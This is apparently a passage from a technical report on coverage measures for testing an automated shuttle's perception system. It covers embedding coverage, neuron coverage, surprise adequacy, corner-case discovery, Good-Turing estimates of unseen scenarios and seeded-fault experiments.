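E[coverage] = 1 − [(N−1)(N−2)…(N−k)] / [(M+N−1)(M+N−2)…(M+N−k)]

To see why, we can rank all the other images, from both sets, by their distance from one operating image. That image's ball contains no test image only if the k nearest images are all operating images. With two large sets of equal size, each of these has about a one-half chance of being an operating image, so the probability of an empty ball is about 2⁻ᵏ. Expected coverage is therefore about 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, which is 0.97 for k = 5. Of 10,000 operating images, about 312 will have no test nearby even if the tests match operation perfectly.

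A score of 1 is therefore not the target, and it can indicate a problem. If someone copied the operating images into the test set, every ball would contain its own centre and coverage would be exactly 1.

The expected score also depends on the sizes of the two sets. In the six-point example it is 82 percent, so the tests' score of 50 percent is 32 points too low. If the team compares 1,000 perfectly representative tests with 10,000 operating images at k = 5, the expected score is only 38 percent. With sets of equal size, raising k to 10 increases the expected score to 99.9 percent. A coverage figure means little unless the team also reports N, M and k.

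The formula also assumes independent images. If the team uses every video frame, a frame's five nearest neighbours will usually come from the same second of the same drive. The balls will be tiny, so tests from other drives will rarely fall inside them. Using one frame per encounter avoids most of this problem.

Missing a rare condition in the tests hardly affects the score. If 1 percent of 10,000 operating images show snow and none of the 10,000 tests do, coverage falls only from about 97 to 96 percent. The list of uncovered images is much more informative. If the encoder separates snow from other conditions, the list will contain all 100 snowy images and about 310 others, so snow will make up about a quarter of the list but only 1 percent of the data. Neither the score nor the list can reveal a condition that is also missing from the operating images.

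### Precision, recall and outliers

Naeem and colleagues wanted to replace the versions of precision and recall that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed in 2019. Precision is the share of tests that lie in at least one operating image's ball. Recall is the share of operating images that lie in at least one ball drawn around a test.

Precision and recall are both vulnerable to outliers. In the example, the corrupted test is at 18 and its second-nearest test is at 2.4, so its ball runs from 2.4 to 33.6 and contains every night-time image. Recall is therefore 100 percent, although the tests include no cyclist at night. Precision is 83 percent because the corrupted test lies outside all the operating balls. A single corrupted operating image at 30 would raise precision to 100 percent, because its ball would run from 9 to 51 and contain the corrupted test.

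Naeem and colleagues found similar effects in larger experiments. For two samples from the same 64-dimensional distribution, precision was 0.68 and recall 0.67, while density was 1.06 and coverage 0.97. When they added distorted outliers to sets of generated faces and bedrooms, recall rose by more than 11 and 15 percent, but coverage rose by less than 2 percent. They also gradually replaced the nonzero digits in a set of handwritten digits with zeros. Coverage fell steadily, but recall did not fall until more than 90 percent of the images were zeros. Recall could likewise stay the same while a shuttle test set slowly filled up with easy daylight drives.

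### Choosing the encoder

The choice of encoder can change the result more than the data do. Naeem and colleagues evaluated generated recordings of spoken digits, converted into images of their sound frequencies. Coverage was 2 percent with an encoder trained on ordinary photographs and 65 percent with an untrained encoder with random parameters. They consider the higher figure more sensible because the recordings included a variety of digits. However, the untrained encoder produced 64 numbers per input and the trained one 4,096, which may explain part of the difference.

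Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that comparing the diversity of two test sets requires first choosing a space to measure it in. Two images that look identical to a person can produce very different outputs inside a network, and images that look very different can produce similar outputs.

One candidate for the shuttle's encoder is its own perception network, because its features reflect what the shuttle's decisions depend on. Yildiz and colleagues also used the network's sensor features to label situations. But if the network never learned to recognise a white cane, it may produce almost the same embedding for a pedestrian with a cane as for one without. The tests could then include no white canes and still score 97 percent coverage, hiding the kind of fault the team is looking for. The team should therefore also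 use an encoder that someone else trained on different data.

A team can check any encoder by creating a gap on purpose. For example, it could remove every cyclist without lamps from a labelled test set and see whether images of such cyclists then dominate the list of uncovered images. If they don't, the encoder is unsuitable for finding that gap. This check works only for features the team has thought of, so it cannot show that the encoder picks up everything relevant to safety.

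### Neuron coverage

Some measures use the outputs of neurons inside the network under test, without comparing two data sets. The best known is neuron coverage, which *DeepXplore* introduced as a counterpart to code coverage. It is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test. The idea is that if no test activates a neuron, the tests may have missed part of the network's logic.

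In *DeepXplore*'s experiments, 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 percent of the neurons in three networks. Yet *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly 100 percent. Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) measured neuron coverage in the language model Llama-2 using the same texts at two thresholds, and got 96.6 percent at 0.25 and 37.1 percent at 0.75.

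Finer versions record more than whether a neuron was active. One divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced during training into sections, like the bins of an attribute, and counts the sections that the tests reach. Another counts the neurons whose output goes beyond that range. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), *TensorFuzz* instead groups neuron outputs into clusters and measures coverage by the number of clusters. It starts a new cluster when an output is far enough from the others.

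Clusters can be very easy to cover. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues applied another clustering method to a standard test set of 10,000 small photographs and obtained 40 clusters, so 40 images, one from each cluster, were enough to cover them all. Those 40 images get the same coverage score as the full 10,000, but they are as good a test set only if the uniformity hypothesis holds in every cluster.

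### Surprise adequacy

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, compare each test with the training data. They argue that a good test set should range from familiar inputs to quite unfamiliar ones. For a classifier, they measure the surprise of an input x as

DSA(x) = ‖a(x) − a(xₐ)‖ / ‖a(xₐ) − a(x_b)‖,

where a(x) is the vector of neuron outputs for x, xₐ is the nearest training input that the network puts in the same class as x, and x_b is the training input nearest to xₐ in any other class. Suppose the shuttle classifies a test image as a cyclist. The nearest training cyclist is at distance 2, and the nearest training image of anything else is at distance 8 from that cyclist. The surprise is 2/8 = 0.25. A stranger-looking cyclist at distance 6 from the same training image would score 0.75. For tasks without classes, such as choosing a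 steering angle, they use a kernel density estimate of the neuron outputs and take the negative logarithm of the density.

They divide the range from 0 to an upper limit into bins and measure coverage as the percentage of bins filled. With ten bins and a limit of 2, the two cyclists fall into different bins, so coverage is 20 percent. Raising the limit to 10 puts both in the same bin and lowers coverage to 10 percent. Some limit is necessary because an input can be arbitrarily surprising without being relevant. Kim, Feldt and Yoo give the example of testing a classifier for animal photos with a picture of a traffic sign.

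A single surprise score also doesn't show why an input is surprising. If a cyclist in fog and a cyclist carrying a ladder both score 0.75, they fall in the same bin, so testing either one covers it.

Surprise scores can also help select inputs for retraining. Kim, Feldt and Yoo report that choosing inputs across a wide range of surprise improved accuracy by up to 77.5 percent on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, 2021) describes several weaknesses in the method. In the original experiments, the choice of network layer could change the score for recognising unusual inputs from 0.99 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The number of distance calculations also grows with the product of the two data sets' sizes, so comparing 10,000 tests with a million training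 images takes ten billion calculations. Weiss and colleagues cut the running time by up to 97 percent, but they also found that the scores can be highly sensitive to randomness in training. If the shuttle team retrained its network on the same data, its surprise coverage could change even though its tests had not.

### Does neuron coverage find errors?

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) challenged neuron coverage most directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They generated 2,095 test suites with over 200,000 images for eight networks, including two that steer a car, and changed a standard attack method so that it also raised neuron coverage. The correlation between neuron coverage and the share of successful attacks was strongly positive in only 2 of 64 results and negative in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural,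 with a negative correlation between coverage and naturalness in 44 of 64 results.

In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) used coverage-guided tests to retrain eight models. Raising coverage did not consistently make the models more accurate on adversarial examples. The coverage-guided methods also altered images more visibly than ordinary attacks did. For the shuttle, some of the resulting images might lie outside the ODD.

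*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that earlier work found more errors at high coverage because it searched for adversarial examples, not because of the coverage itself. Adversarial examples occur almost everywhere in the finely divided space of neuron outputs, where natural inputs are very sparse.

Most of this evidence concerns deliberate attacks, so we can infer little from it about natural errors, such as missing a cyclist in fog. The results for natural errors are somewhat more favourable. In *NPC* (2022), neuron coverage and its multi-section version rose with the number of natural errors in the test suite, but not always with the number of adversarial ones.

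Ren and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on language models in 2026. They took 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each, one with a harmless change, such as "Htow" for "How", and one with a change that made the model fail, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". Averaged over the 33 combinations of measure and model type in their detailed results, the harmless copies raised coverage by 4.6 percentage points and the harmful ones by 4.8. Their abstract gives the difference as 0.32 points, and the main text as 0.28. Many of the individual differences were statistically significant, but a tester could not use a gap this small to tell whether new inputs make the model fail.

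The measures did better at detecting variety. They tracked the diversity of the inputs in 26 of the 33 combinations and the balance between categories in 30. Using coverage to guide test generation produced 3 to 5 percent more adversarial examples.

A newer measure, Neural Coverage, uses the variances and covariances of neuron outputs and needs no threshold. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues show that it can fall when a team adds tests. If a neuron's outputs for two tests are +10 and −10, the variance is 100; two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. Its inventors ignore any test that lowers the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling one set of images changed the result by up to 10.4 percent. In every case, a single layer supplied more than 89 percent of the total. Two of the critics, Kim and Yoo, had invented a rival measure, surprise adequacy,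 but readers can check the variance calculation themselves.

An assessor should therefore give neuron coverage very little weight as evidence of safety. Developers can still use it during development as a rough check that a new batch of tests differs from the existing ones.

### When every image is about equally far away

Distances between embeddings can become too similar to be useful when there are many features. Among 10,000 points with two independent features that follow the same normal distribution, the farthest point from a typical point is hundreds of times as far away as the nearest. With 4,096 such features, the farthest is only about 8 percent farther away than the nearest.

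Two matching samples still score 97 percent despite this loss of contrast, because coverage depends only on the order of the distances. But the loss makes the score very sensitive to small differences between the sets. Suppose each set has 10,000 images, k is 5, and the test features have the same average as the operating features but spread 5 percent more widely. Coverage then falls to about 85 percent with 64 features and almost to zero with 4,096. If the test features instead spread 5 percent less widely than the operating features, coverage with 4,096 features rises to 100 percent, so the less varied test set scores better.

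Real embeddings are less extreme because many of their features are correlated. Still, a new camera or a different compression setting could shift all the features slightly and change the coverage figure even if the images show the same kinds of scenes. One remedy is to keep only the few dozen directions in which the operating images vary most, and to repeat the calculation with different numbers of directions. This can discard a rare but important feature such as white canes, which contribute almost nothing to the total variation.

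The team should also split its operating drives at random into two halves and measure how well one half covers the other. The result is a realistic target for that encoder and data. If one half covers 90 percent of the other, 88 percent is a good score for a test set of the same size.

### Turning a gap into a test

An empty cell in the shuttle's table identifies a scene the team should record next, such as a cyclist on snow at night. The team can't tell what to record from a neuron that never became active, and possibly no real scene would activate it. Coverage based on operating images is easier to act on because every uncovered ball has a real image at its centre, though that image may be uncovered for a harmless reason, such as a different exposure setting.

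To find the reason, the team can group the uncovered images and compare their attributes with those of the whole operating set. If 40 percent of the uncovered images were taken at dusk, compared with 10 percent of all operating images, the team should look for more dusk drives. If no listed attribute stands out, someone has to look at the images themselves. They might notice low sun behind many of the cyclists, and the team could then add low sun to its table and test it deliberately.

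Kim, Humbatova and colleagues describe another approach, input distribution coverage, which Dola, Dwyer and Soffa published in 2023. The method trains a network to compress each input into a few latent features, divides each feature's range into bins, and counts the combinations of bins that the tests contain, as in t-way coverage. The latent features need not correspond to anything an engineer could name, so the missing combinations may still be hard to interpret.

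### Does it predict performance?

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues reported that input distribution coverage correlated strongly with fault detection. But there is little recent evidence that any measure in feature space predicts how well a system will perform, and most of that evidence concerns the choice of individual tests, not the coverage of a whole set.

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) is the largest recent comparison. It covers 17 models that classify computer code, for example as vulnerable or safe, and assumes that experts can check only 200 outputs per model. It compares two kinds of score for picking those outputs: the model's uncertainty about its answer, and surprise measures based on its internal representation. Uncertainty was better for finding failures early. The surprise measures were more robust for estimating overall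 accuracy, but results varied substantially between tasks and models. As with importance sampling, testers have to reweight a sample chosen this way before using it to estimate accuracy.

The shuttle team could use the same approach when it has far more recordings than it can label. It could pick one batch by uncertainty to look for faults, and another by surprise, suitably reweighted, to estimate the failure rate. Neither result would let the team convert a coverage of 90 or 97 percent into a failure rate. To do that, it would need to show that its own system fails more often on images far from the training data, and repeat the check after each retraining.

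## Finding corner cases and estimating what has not been seen

The shuttle team can look for empty cells in its table, or for operating images with no test nearby. Neither search will find a horse if the table has no row for animals and no horse has yet crossed the route. A corner case, sometimes called an edge case, is a rare or unusual input or combination of conditions that may make the system fail. The team can look for corner cases in several ways and estimate how often the shuttle will meet something that all of them missed.

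### Five levels of corner case

Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, sort corner cases for cameras into five levels, from the easiest to detect to the hardest. Most of their examples have no place in the shuttle's table:

| Level | What is unusual | Examples | In the shuttle's table? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Part or all of the image | Dirt on the windscreen; glare from a setting sun | No |
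| Domain | The general conditions | Heavy snow; traffic on the other side of the road | Snow only |
| Object | A single thing | A bear in a residential street; a person on crutches | No |
| Scene | Familiar things in an odd place or number | A fallen tree; a street demonstration | Only the number of road users |
| Scenario | The course of events | A person steps out from behind a parked trailer | No |

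*One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) uses a version of the corner case categories by Heidecker and colleagues that separates hardware faults, such as dead pixels, from physical effects, such as dirt or overexposure.

Breitenstein and colleagues divide the scenario level further. Risky scenarios are familiar but could end in a collision, such as overtaking a cyclist. Novel scenarios are unfamiliar but harmless, such as joining a motorway for the first time. Anomalous scenarios are unfamiliar and dangerous. The ISO 21448 standard makes the same distinctions. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) explain in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that developers must evaluate the known hazardous scenarios one by one and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough.

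Some corner cases are not visible. A careful driver slows down beside parked cars because a child might run out, even when no child is in sight. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) points out that the current image lacks the necessary context, so a method that examines single images cannot find such cases.

### Rare values, rare combinations and unlisted categories

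How the team should handle a corner case depends on why the case is missing from its data. Ice, for example, is a rare value of an attribute already in the table, so the team knows it needs more drives on ice and can count them.

A rare combination can consist entirely of ordinary things. Koopman's 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign. If the person is resting a hand on a fixed signpost, the vehicle should stop, let them cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the vehicle must wait until the worker turns it round. Any decent training set contains all three things, so checking for each one would not reveal that a combination is missing. Pairwise coverage would not reveal it either, unless somebody had made "who is holding the sign" an attribute.

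A category that nobody listed has no bin, so coverage figures leave it out. For example, Koopman has seen stop signs where road traffic gives way to crossing jet fighters. Unlisted categories can also be common. Koopman's team once tested a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Koopman therefore defines an edge case as something rare in the training data, whether or not it is rare in the world.

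### Where to look, and what each method misses

Expert hazard analysis begins with causes. Engineers ask what could blind the camera or cause planning errors, then list the conditions that would trigger these failures. This can identify a danger before anyone has met it, but the list includes only conditions the experts think of. To account for conditions they miss, *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) adds an explicit "novel triggering condition" to the experts' model. If the shuttle missed more cyclists than rain, darkness and glare could explain, the team would assign the excess to this condition and start looking for the cause.

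Fleet data can contain things nobody imagined, but finding them takes more and more driving. *Dash2Sim* (2026) notes that each additional hour yields mostly common scenes. For an event that happens once in 1,000 hours, a team needs about 3,000 hours of driving for a 95 percent chance of recording it. Customers' cars drive far more than test vehicles do, but storage, transmission and privacy limit the data that can be collected from them. To work within these limits, Reichenbächer and colleagues are developing a method that reduces each drive to a sequence of actions, such as lane changes, each described by a fitted curve. This saves a lot of space, but nobody can later search for details that were not stored, such as what a pedestrian was carrying.

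Engineers also have to find the dangerous moments in the recordings. According to *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026), hazards are so scarce in ordinary driving data that risk predictions often become too smooth, which can hide real collision risks.

Anomaly detectors search for corner cases automatically. Some use a network that learns to compress and rebuild normal images, on the assumption that it will rebuild unusual ones badly. Others predict the next video frame and compare it with the real one, which suits scenario-level corner cases. A third group uses the perception network's confidence, or scores based on its embeddings. Koopman warns that learned systems tend to be overconfident in corner cases, so confidence may be an unreliable way to find them.

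False alarms are a problem even for a good detector. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is a corner case, and a detector flags 95 percent of corner cases and 1 percent of ordinary scenes. In a million scenes, it will flag about 95 corner cases and 10,000 ordinary scenes, and someone has to review them all.

Generated scenes are cheap to produce and can combine conditions that rarely occur together. Koopman expects them to help with some rare combinations but not to solve the problem. In *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, one practitioner said that AI-generated critical scenarios can be unrealistic or unrepresentative of real driving. The study found that practitioners still lack a reliable way to tell whether their scenarios are comprehensive and realistic enough.

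*WM-Cov* proposes stopping tests in generated scenes once, over a recent window of tests, coverage has almost stopped growing, hardly any new types of failure have appeared, and the uncertainty about the failure rate is small. There must also be few faulty scenes and no unresolved gaps in the required bins. This is a sensible way to avoid wasting computing time, but new failures may stop appearing because the generator produces less variety than the real world.

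### Two checks on a scenario catalogue

Once the team has recordings and a catalogue of scenario types, it can check whether the recorded scenarios span the ODD and whether the catalogue accounts for everything in the recordings. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) addresses both questions.

For the ODD, they label each scenario with tags, such as "lorry" or "vehicle to the left". Let L be the set of tags, C the set of scenario categories, and N(l, c) the number of recorded scenarios of category c with tag l. If the team wants n examples of each combination, then

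tag coverage = (1 / (n × |L| × |C|)) × Σ min(n, N(l, c)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of a tag and a category. For the recordings, let T be the set of recorded moments and M(t) the number of catalogued scenarios under way at moment t. Then

time coverage = (1 / (n × |T|)) × Σ min(n, M(t)).

With n = 1, this is the share of moments that belong to at least one catalogued scenario. Two further measures are the share of nearby road users that have a role in a catalogued scenario, and the share of their time nearby that they spend in such a role.

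De Gelder and colleagues tried these measures on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, with 10 categories and 18 tags. Tag coverage was 100 percent for n = 10. For n = 100, their counts give 96.6 percent, mainly because vehicles seldom changed lanes during two of the rarer categories. None of the 18 tags concerns weather or light, so the 100 percent figure does not measure coverage of rain or darkness.

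Time coverage was about 75 percent. During the remaining quarter of the time, no other vehicle was doing anything on the list. Adding one category, "no leading vehicle", raised coverage to 100 percent.

That jump shows how easily a team can raise time coverage. De Gelder and colleagues acknowledge that two categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere", would also cover every moment while describing almost nothing. False detections raise time coverage too. A more detailed catalogue describes the recordings better, but it creates more combinations of tag and category to fill, so tag coverage tends to fall. The uncovered moments are therefore more useful than the percentage, because someone can watch them and decide whether the catalogue lacks a category.

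### The Good-Turing estimate

Neither check covers events that did not happen while the cameras were running. If the team estimates each category's probability from its share of the recordings, it gives every unseen category a probability of zero. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the total probability of the unseen categories the missing mass. Here, it is the chance that the next scene will belong to a category the team has never recorded.

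*Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts how I. J. Good and Alan Turing, while working on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, found a way to estimate the probability that the next observation belongs to a category not yet seen. Their method uses f₁, the number of categories that appear exactly once.

Suppose the team records n independent scenes, and category x has probability pₓ. The category stays unseen with probability (1 − pₓ)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is

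E[M₀] = Σ pₓ (1 − pₓ)ⁿ.

The category appears exactly once with probability n pₓ (1 − pₓ)ⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n scenes could be the one that contains it. Adding this up over all categories and dividing by n gives

E[f₁] / n = Σ pₓ (1 − pₓ)ⁿ⁻¹.

The two sums differ only by a factor of (1 − pₓ) in each term, and their totals differ by at most 1/n. The team can therefore estimate the missing mass as f₁/n without knowing the probabilities or even the number of categories.

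If 40 categories appear exactly once in 10,000 scenes, the estimated chance that a new scene belongs to an unseen category is 40 / 10,000, or 0.4 percent. A fleet that encounters a million scenes a day would then encounter about 4,000 a day from categories missing from the recordings. Some of those scenes would share a category, so there would be fewer than 4,000 new categories. If another 15 categories appear exactly twice in the recordings, the standard error is about √(40 + 2 × 15) / 10,000, or 0.08 percentage points, so the daily number of scenes from missing categories could plausibly be anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,600.

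The shuttle may handle many of these events well. But unless the team can show that it does, the unseen share limits how low a risk the team can claim from these recordings.

A separate calculation gives an upper limit on the probability of an empty category that the team named in advance. At 95 percent confidence, the limit after n scenes is −ln(0.05)/n, or about 0.03 percent for 10,000 scenes. For the limits on k such categories to hold together at the same confidence, the team replaces 0.05 with 0.05/k. With 1,000 categories and 10,000 scenes, each limit is about 0.1 percent.

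The team can also track how discoveries slow over time. The reliability consultancy JHP, in its *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (2025), treats each new type of scenario in a recording campaign as an event and fits the Crow-AMSAA model, which engineers normally use to track failures during product testing. In this model, the expected number of types found by time t is λtᵝ, so the current discovery rate is β times the number found so far, divided by t. Suppose the shuttle's 10,000 scenes took 1,000 hours and contained 100 categories, and the fitted β is 0.4. The rate is then 0.04 new categories an hour. At ten scenes an hour, 0.4 percent of scenes would show a new category, which matches the Good-Turing estimate. A large difference between the two estimates would suggest that conditions had changed during the campaign.

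### When to stop collecting

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, turn the question round and ask how many scenarios a team must record before it can call its list complete. They treat this as a coupon collector's problem, named after the puzzle of how many packets a collector must buy to get every picture in a series:

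1. Sort the recorded scenarios into types and calculate each type's share.
2. Add an imaginary unseen type with probability p_new, and scale the other shares down to make room for it.
3. Simulate random draws many times to find S, the number of scenarios needed to see every type at least once with a chosen confidence, such as 99 percent.
4. Stop if the team has more than S scenarios and no new type has appeared. Otherwise, continue collecting.

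In one invented example, a team has recorded 50,000 motorway scenarios of 45 types. For p_new = 0.0001 and 99 percent confidence, the required number of scenarios, S, is 46,561, so the team can stop recording. For p_new = 0.00001, S is 512,982, so the team must continue.

When the imaginary type is much rarer than all the others, S ≈ −ln(1 − confidence) / p_new. This approximation gives about 46,000 for the less rare type and 460,500 for the rarer one. The reported figure for the rarer type is 11 percent higher, which is more than simulation error should explain, but the decision is the same.

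The calculation shows only that a type that common would have had a 99 percent chance of appearing by now. Hauer and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that, with 99 percent probability, no unseen type that common exists. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025), which applies the same rule, limits its claim of completeness to categories more frequent than p_new. A fleet that meets a million scenes a day could still encounter a type with a frequency just below 0.0001 nearly 100 times a day.

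Under this rule, a team cannot stop recording while any known type has fewer than five examples. A type recorded once in R scenarios has an estimated probability of 1/R, and seeing a type that rare with 99 percent confidence takes about 4.6 × R scenarios. The shuttle team has seen 40 categories only once, so it has to keep recording.

### Three assumptions

Both methods assume independent draws. If the team counts video frames instead of encounters, a horse that crosses the road once may appear in 200 frames. Horses then no longer count as a category seen once, and the estimate of what remains unseen can drop almost to zero.

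They also assume stable conditions, so recordings from May to September are little help in predicting which new things will appear in January. Hauer and colleagues similarly note that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios typical of mountains.

Finally, the categories must stay fixed, and the result depends heavily on how fine they are. The Good-Turing estimate is 100 percent if every scene has its own category and zero if all scenes share one. Whoever sorts the scenes must also be able to answer "none of these". Otherwise, a new kind of object, such as a horse, could be filed under "cyclist" and not be counted as new.

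In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the idea from unseen categories to those with fewer than a required number of examples. When they sorted 1,533 recordings of people's movements into 14, 44 and then 78 categories, the share of recordings in these sparse categories grew each time. About 95 percent of the data fell in categories with fewer than five examples both in another set of movement recordings, which used finer categories, and in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis.

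Pal and colleagues take this agreement as evidence of a general property of machine learning in use. This is weak evidence, because almost any data set will reach 95 percent if the categories are fine enough. They also present their method as Good-Turing estimation, but they calculated these results from each category's share of the sample, which gives unseen categories a probability of zero. The shuttle team should choose its categories before it counts, and each category should require the shuttle to behave differently.

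### The heavy-tail argument

Finding and fixing surprises one at a time works only if there are not too many kinds. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two imaginary vehicles that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles:

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of the same kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
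| Kinds met in 1 billion test miles | All, about 10 times each | About 1 percent, nearly all once |
| Miles between surprises once engineers have fixed those kinds | Very many, with luck | 1.01 million |

The distribution in the right-hand column is heavy-tailed, meaning that events that are individually very rare together make up much of the total. After a billion miles of testing and about 1,000 repairs, that vehicle is only 1 percent better.

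Good-Turing estimation can distinguish the two vehicles by estimating the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind. Each vehicle logs about 1,000 surprises. For the vehicle with few kinds, almost certainly none of the 100 kinds appears only once, so the estimate is close to zero. For the other vehicle, about 990 kinds appear exactly once, so the estimate is about 99 percent. A developer that logs surprises honestly can therefore check whether repairs are likely to help, but it must decide what counts as the same kind before examining the log.

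Which vehicle is closer to reality is an empirical question, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" in slides from 2018. By 2026, Koopman considered it unlikely that training would solve the problem in the foreseeable future. *Dash2Sim* lists failures of several companies' vehicles at roadworks between 2022 and 2026. These failures show that variety within one familiar category can keep causing trouble for years, but they don't show how much risk comes from categories nobody has seen.

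*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that rare cases are not necessarily difficult, and that a system can cope with some its developers never saw. The shuttle does not need to recognise a horse if it stops for anything large in its path. Stopping this way leaves far fewer dangerous surprises for a slow vehicle that can stop almost anywhere. It doesn't help when the right response depends on what the object means, as with a hand-held stop sign.

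Developers can also fix whole classes of problems at once. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman accepts that generalising from observed data to classes of unusual situations will help, but adds that vehicles must also detect when they face a surprise. A fix may not work. In the 2026 essay, Koopman cites a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses.

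A third reply relies on monitoring after release. If the operator investigates every near miss and responds quickly, it may fix a problem before that problem causes a crash. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) consider this a possible argument, but say it must account for surprises that occur together. For example, the first snowfall of the year could trigger the same fault in every shuttle in town on the same morning, before anyone has time to respond.

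In practice, the industry relies on people to help vehicles with corner cases. In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) thinks robotaxis still need remote assistants except in tightly limited conditions. For this to work, the vehicle must detect when it needs help, and the assistant must understand the scene, have the time and means to act, and rarely make mistakes. On 12 January 2026, a robotaxi in Austin drove past a school bus that had stopped with its red lights on, an incident Koopman attributes to a remote assistant.

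Staffing is a further limit. If each of the 4,000 unfamiliar events a day took an assistant two minutes, the fleet would need about 133 hours of work a day, or 17 eight-hour shifts. A fleet that meets a million scenes a day could afford that, but 17 shifts would be enough only if the calls arrived evenly. Koopman warns that a power cut could make many vehicles ask for help at once.

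## Testing whether higher coverage finds more faults

Most of the measures described so far rest on the assumption that tests covering more of the domain find more faults. If that is false, the shuttle team could spend months filling empty cells and learn no more than it would have from random tests.

Nobody can check this on the shuttle as it stands, because nobody knows which faults it contains. Engineers therefore put faults in on purpose:

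1. Make several faulty versions of the software, each with one seeded fault.
2. Generate one set of tests that aims for high coverage, and another at random.
3. Give both the same effort, such as the same computing time.
4. Run both on every faulty version and compare the faults they reveal.

Mutation testing automates the first step. A tool makes small changes to the code, and each changed version is a mutant. For example, one mutant might make the shuttle brake for a pedestrian 6 metres ahead instead of 8. Tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) gives the example of a loop that counts up by one and stops at exactly 10. Changing the condition to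 "10 or more" has no effect.

### When even coverage should help

Suppose the domain has 100 equally likely cells and the team can run 100 tests. If a fault makes the shuttle fail everywhere in one cell and nowhere else, one test per cell is certain to find it, while 100 random tests have a 63 percent chance. If the fault instead causes a failure 1 percent of the time in every cell, the overall failure rate is the same, but both methods have a 63 percent chance of finding it.

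Spreading tests evenly across cells helps to the extent that failures are concentrated in particular cells, as the uniformity hypothesis assumes. If some cells are much more likely than others, it can do worse than random testing, because it runs fewer tests in the common cells where the fault may be. *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, by Gay, Staats and colleagues, cites theoretical comparisons that favour even coverage and others that favour random testing.

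### Twice the coverage, the same seven faults

In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) tested whether higher situation coverage finds more faults. Their simulated car searches a road network for a target and must not hit other cars, leave the road or cross the centre line without good reason. They described each map by the distances from the car's start to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the target to the previous junction. Each distance has six levels, which gives 6³ = 216 cells.

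The guided method generated 20,000 maps and simulated only those that filled an empty cell. It ran each of these seven times, once with each seeded fault. The random method ran every map it generated, for the same total computing time. These are the averages over five repetitions:

| | Coverage-guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Maps simulated | about 170 | 218 |
| Cells filled | about 80% | 36% |
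| Seeded faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Maps that revealed all seven | 27% | 20% |
| Faults revealed per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |

The guided maps were slightly better individually, but there were fewer of them because their journeys were longer. For the same computing time, about 46 guided maps and 44 random ones revealed all seven faults. In a separate series of guided tests with coverage between 38 and 68 percent, coverage explained only 17 percent of the variation in the share of runs that revealed a fault (r² = 0.17).

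Hawkins and Alexander suspect that the faults were too easy to find. They had seeded 20 but used only the seven easiest to trigger. The average random map revealed 64 percent of these. If a fault shows up in 64 percent of maps, ten random maps would all miss it only about once in 30,000 attempts, so with 218 maps the random method was almost certain to find all seven.

They chose easy faults because the car was already unreliable. Even without a seeded fault, about a third of runs included an accident. If the code containing a seeded fault had run, the software attributed the accident to that fault. A map on which the car would have crashed anyway could therefore appear to reveal all seven faults, and such maps might account for much of the 27 and 20 percent.

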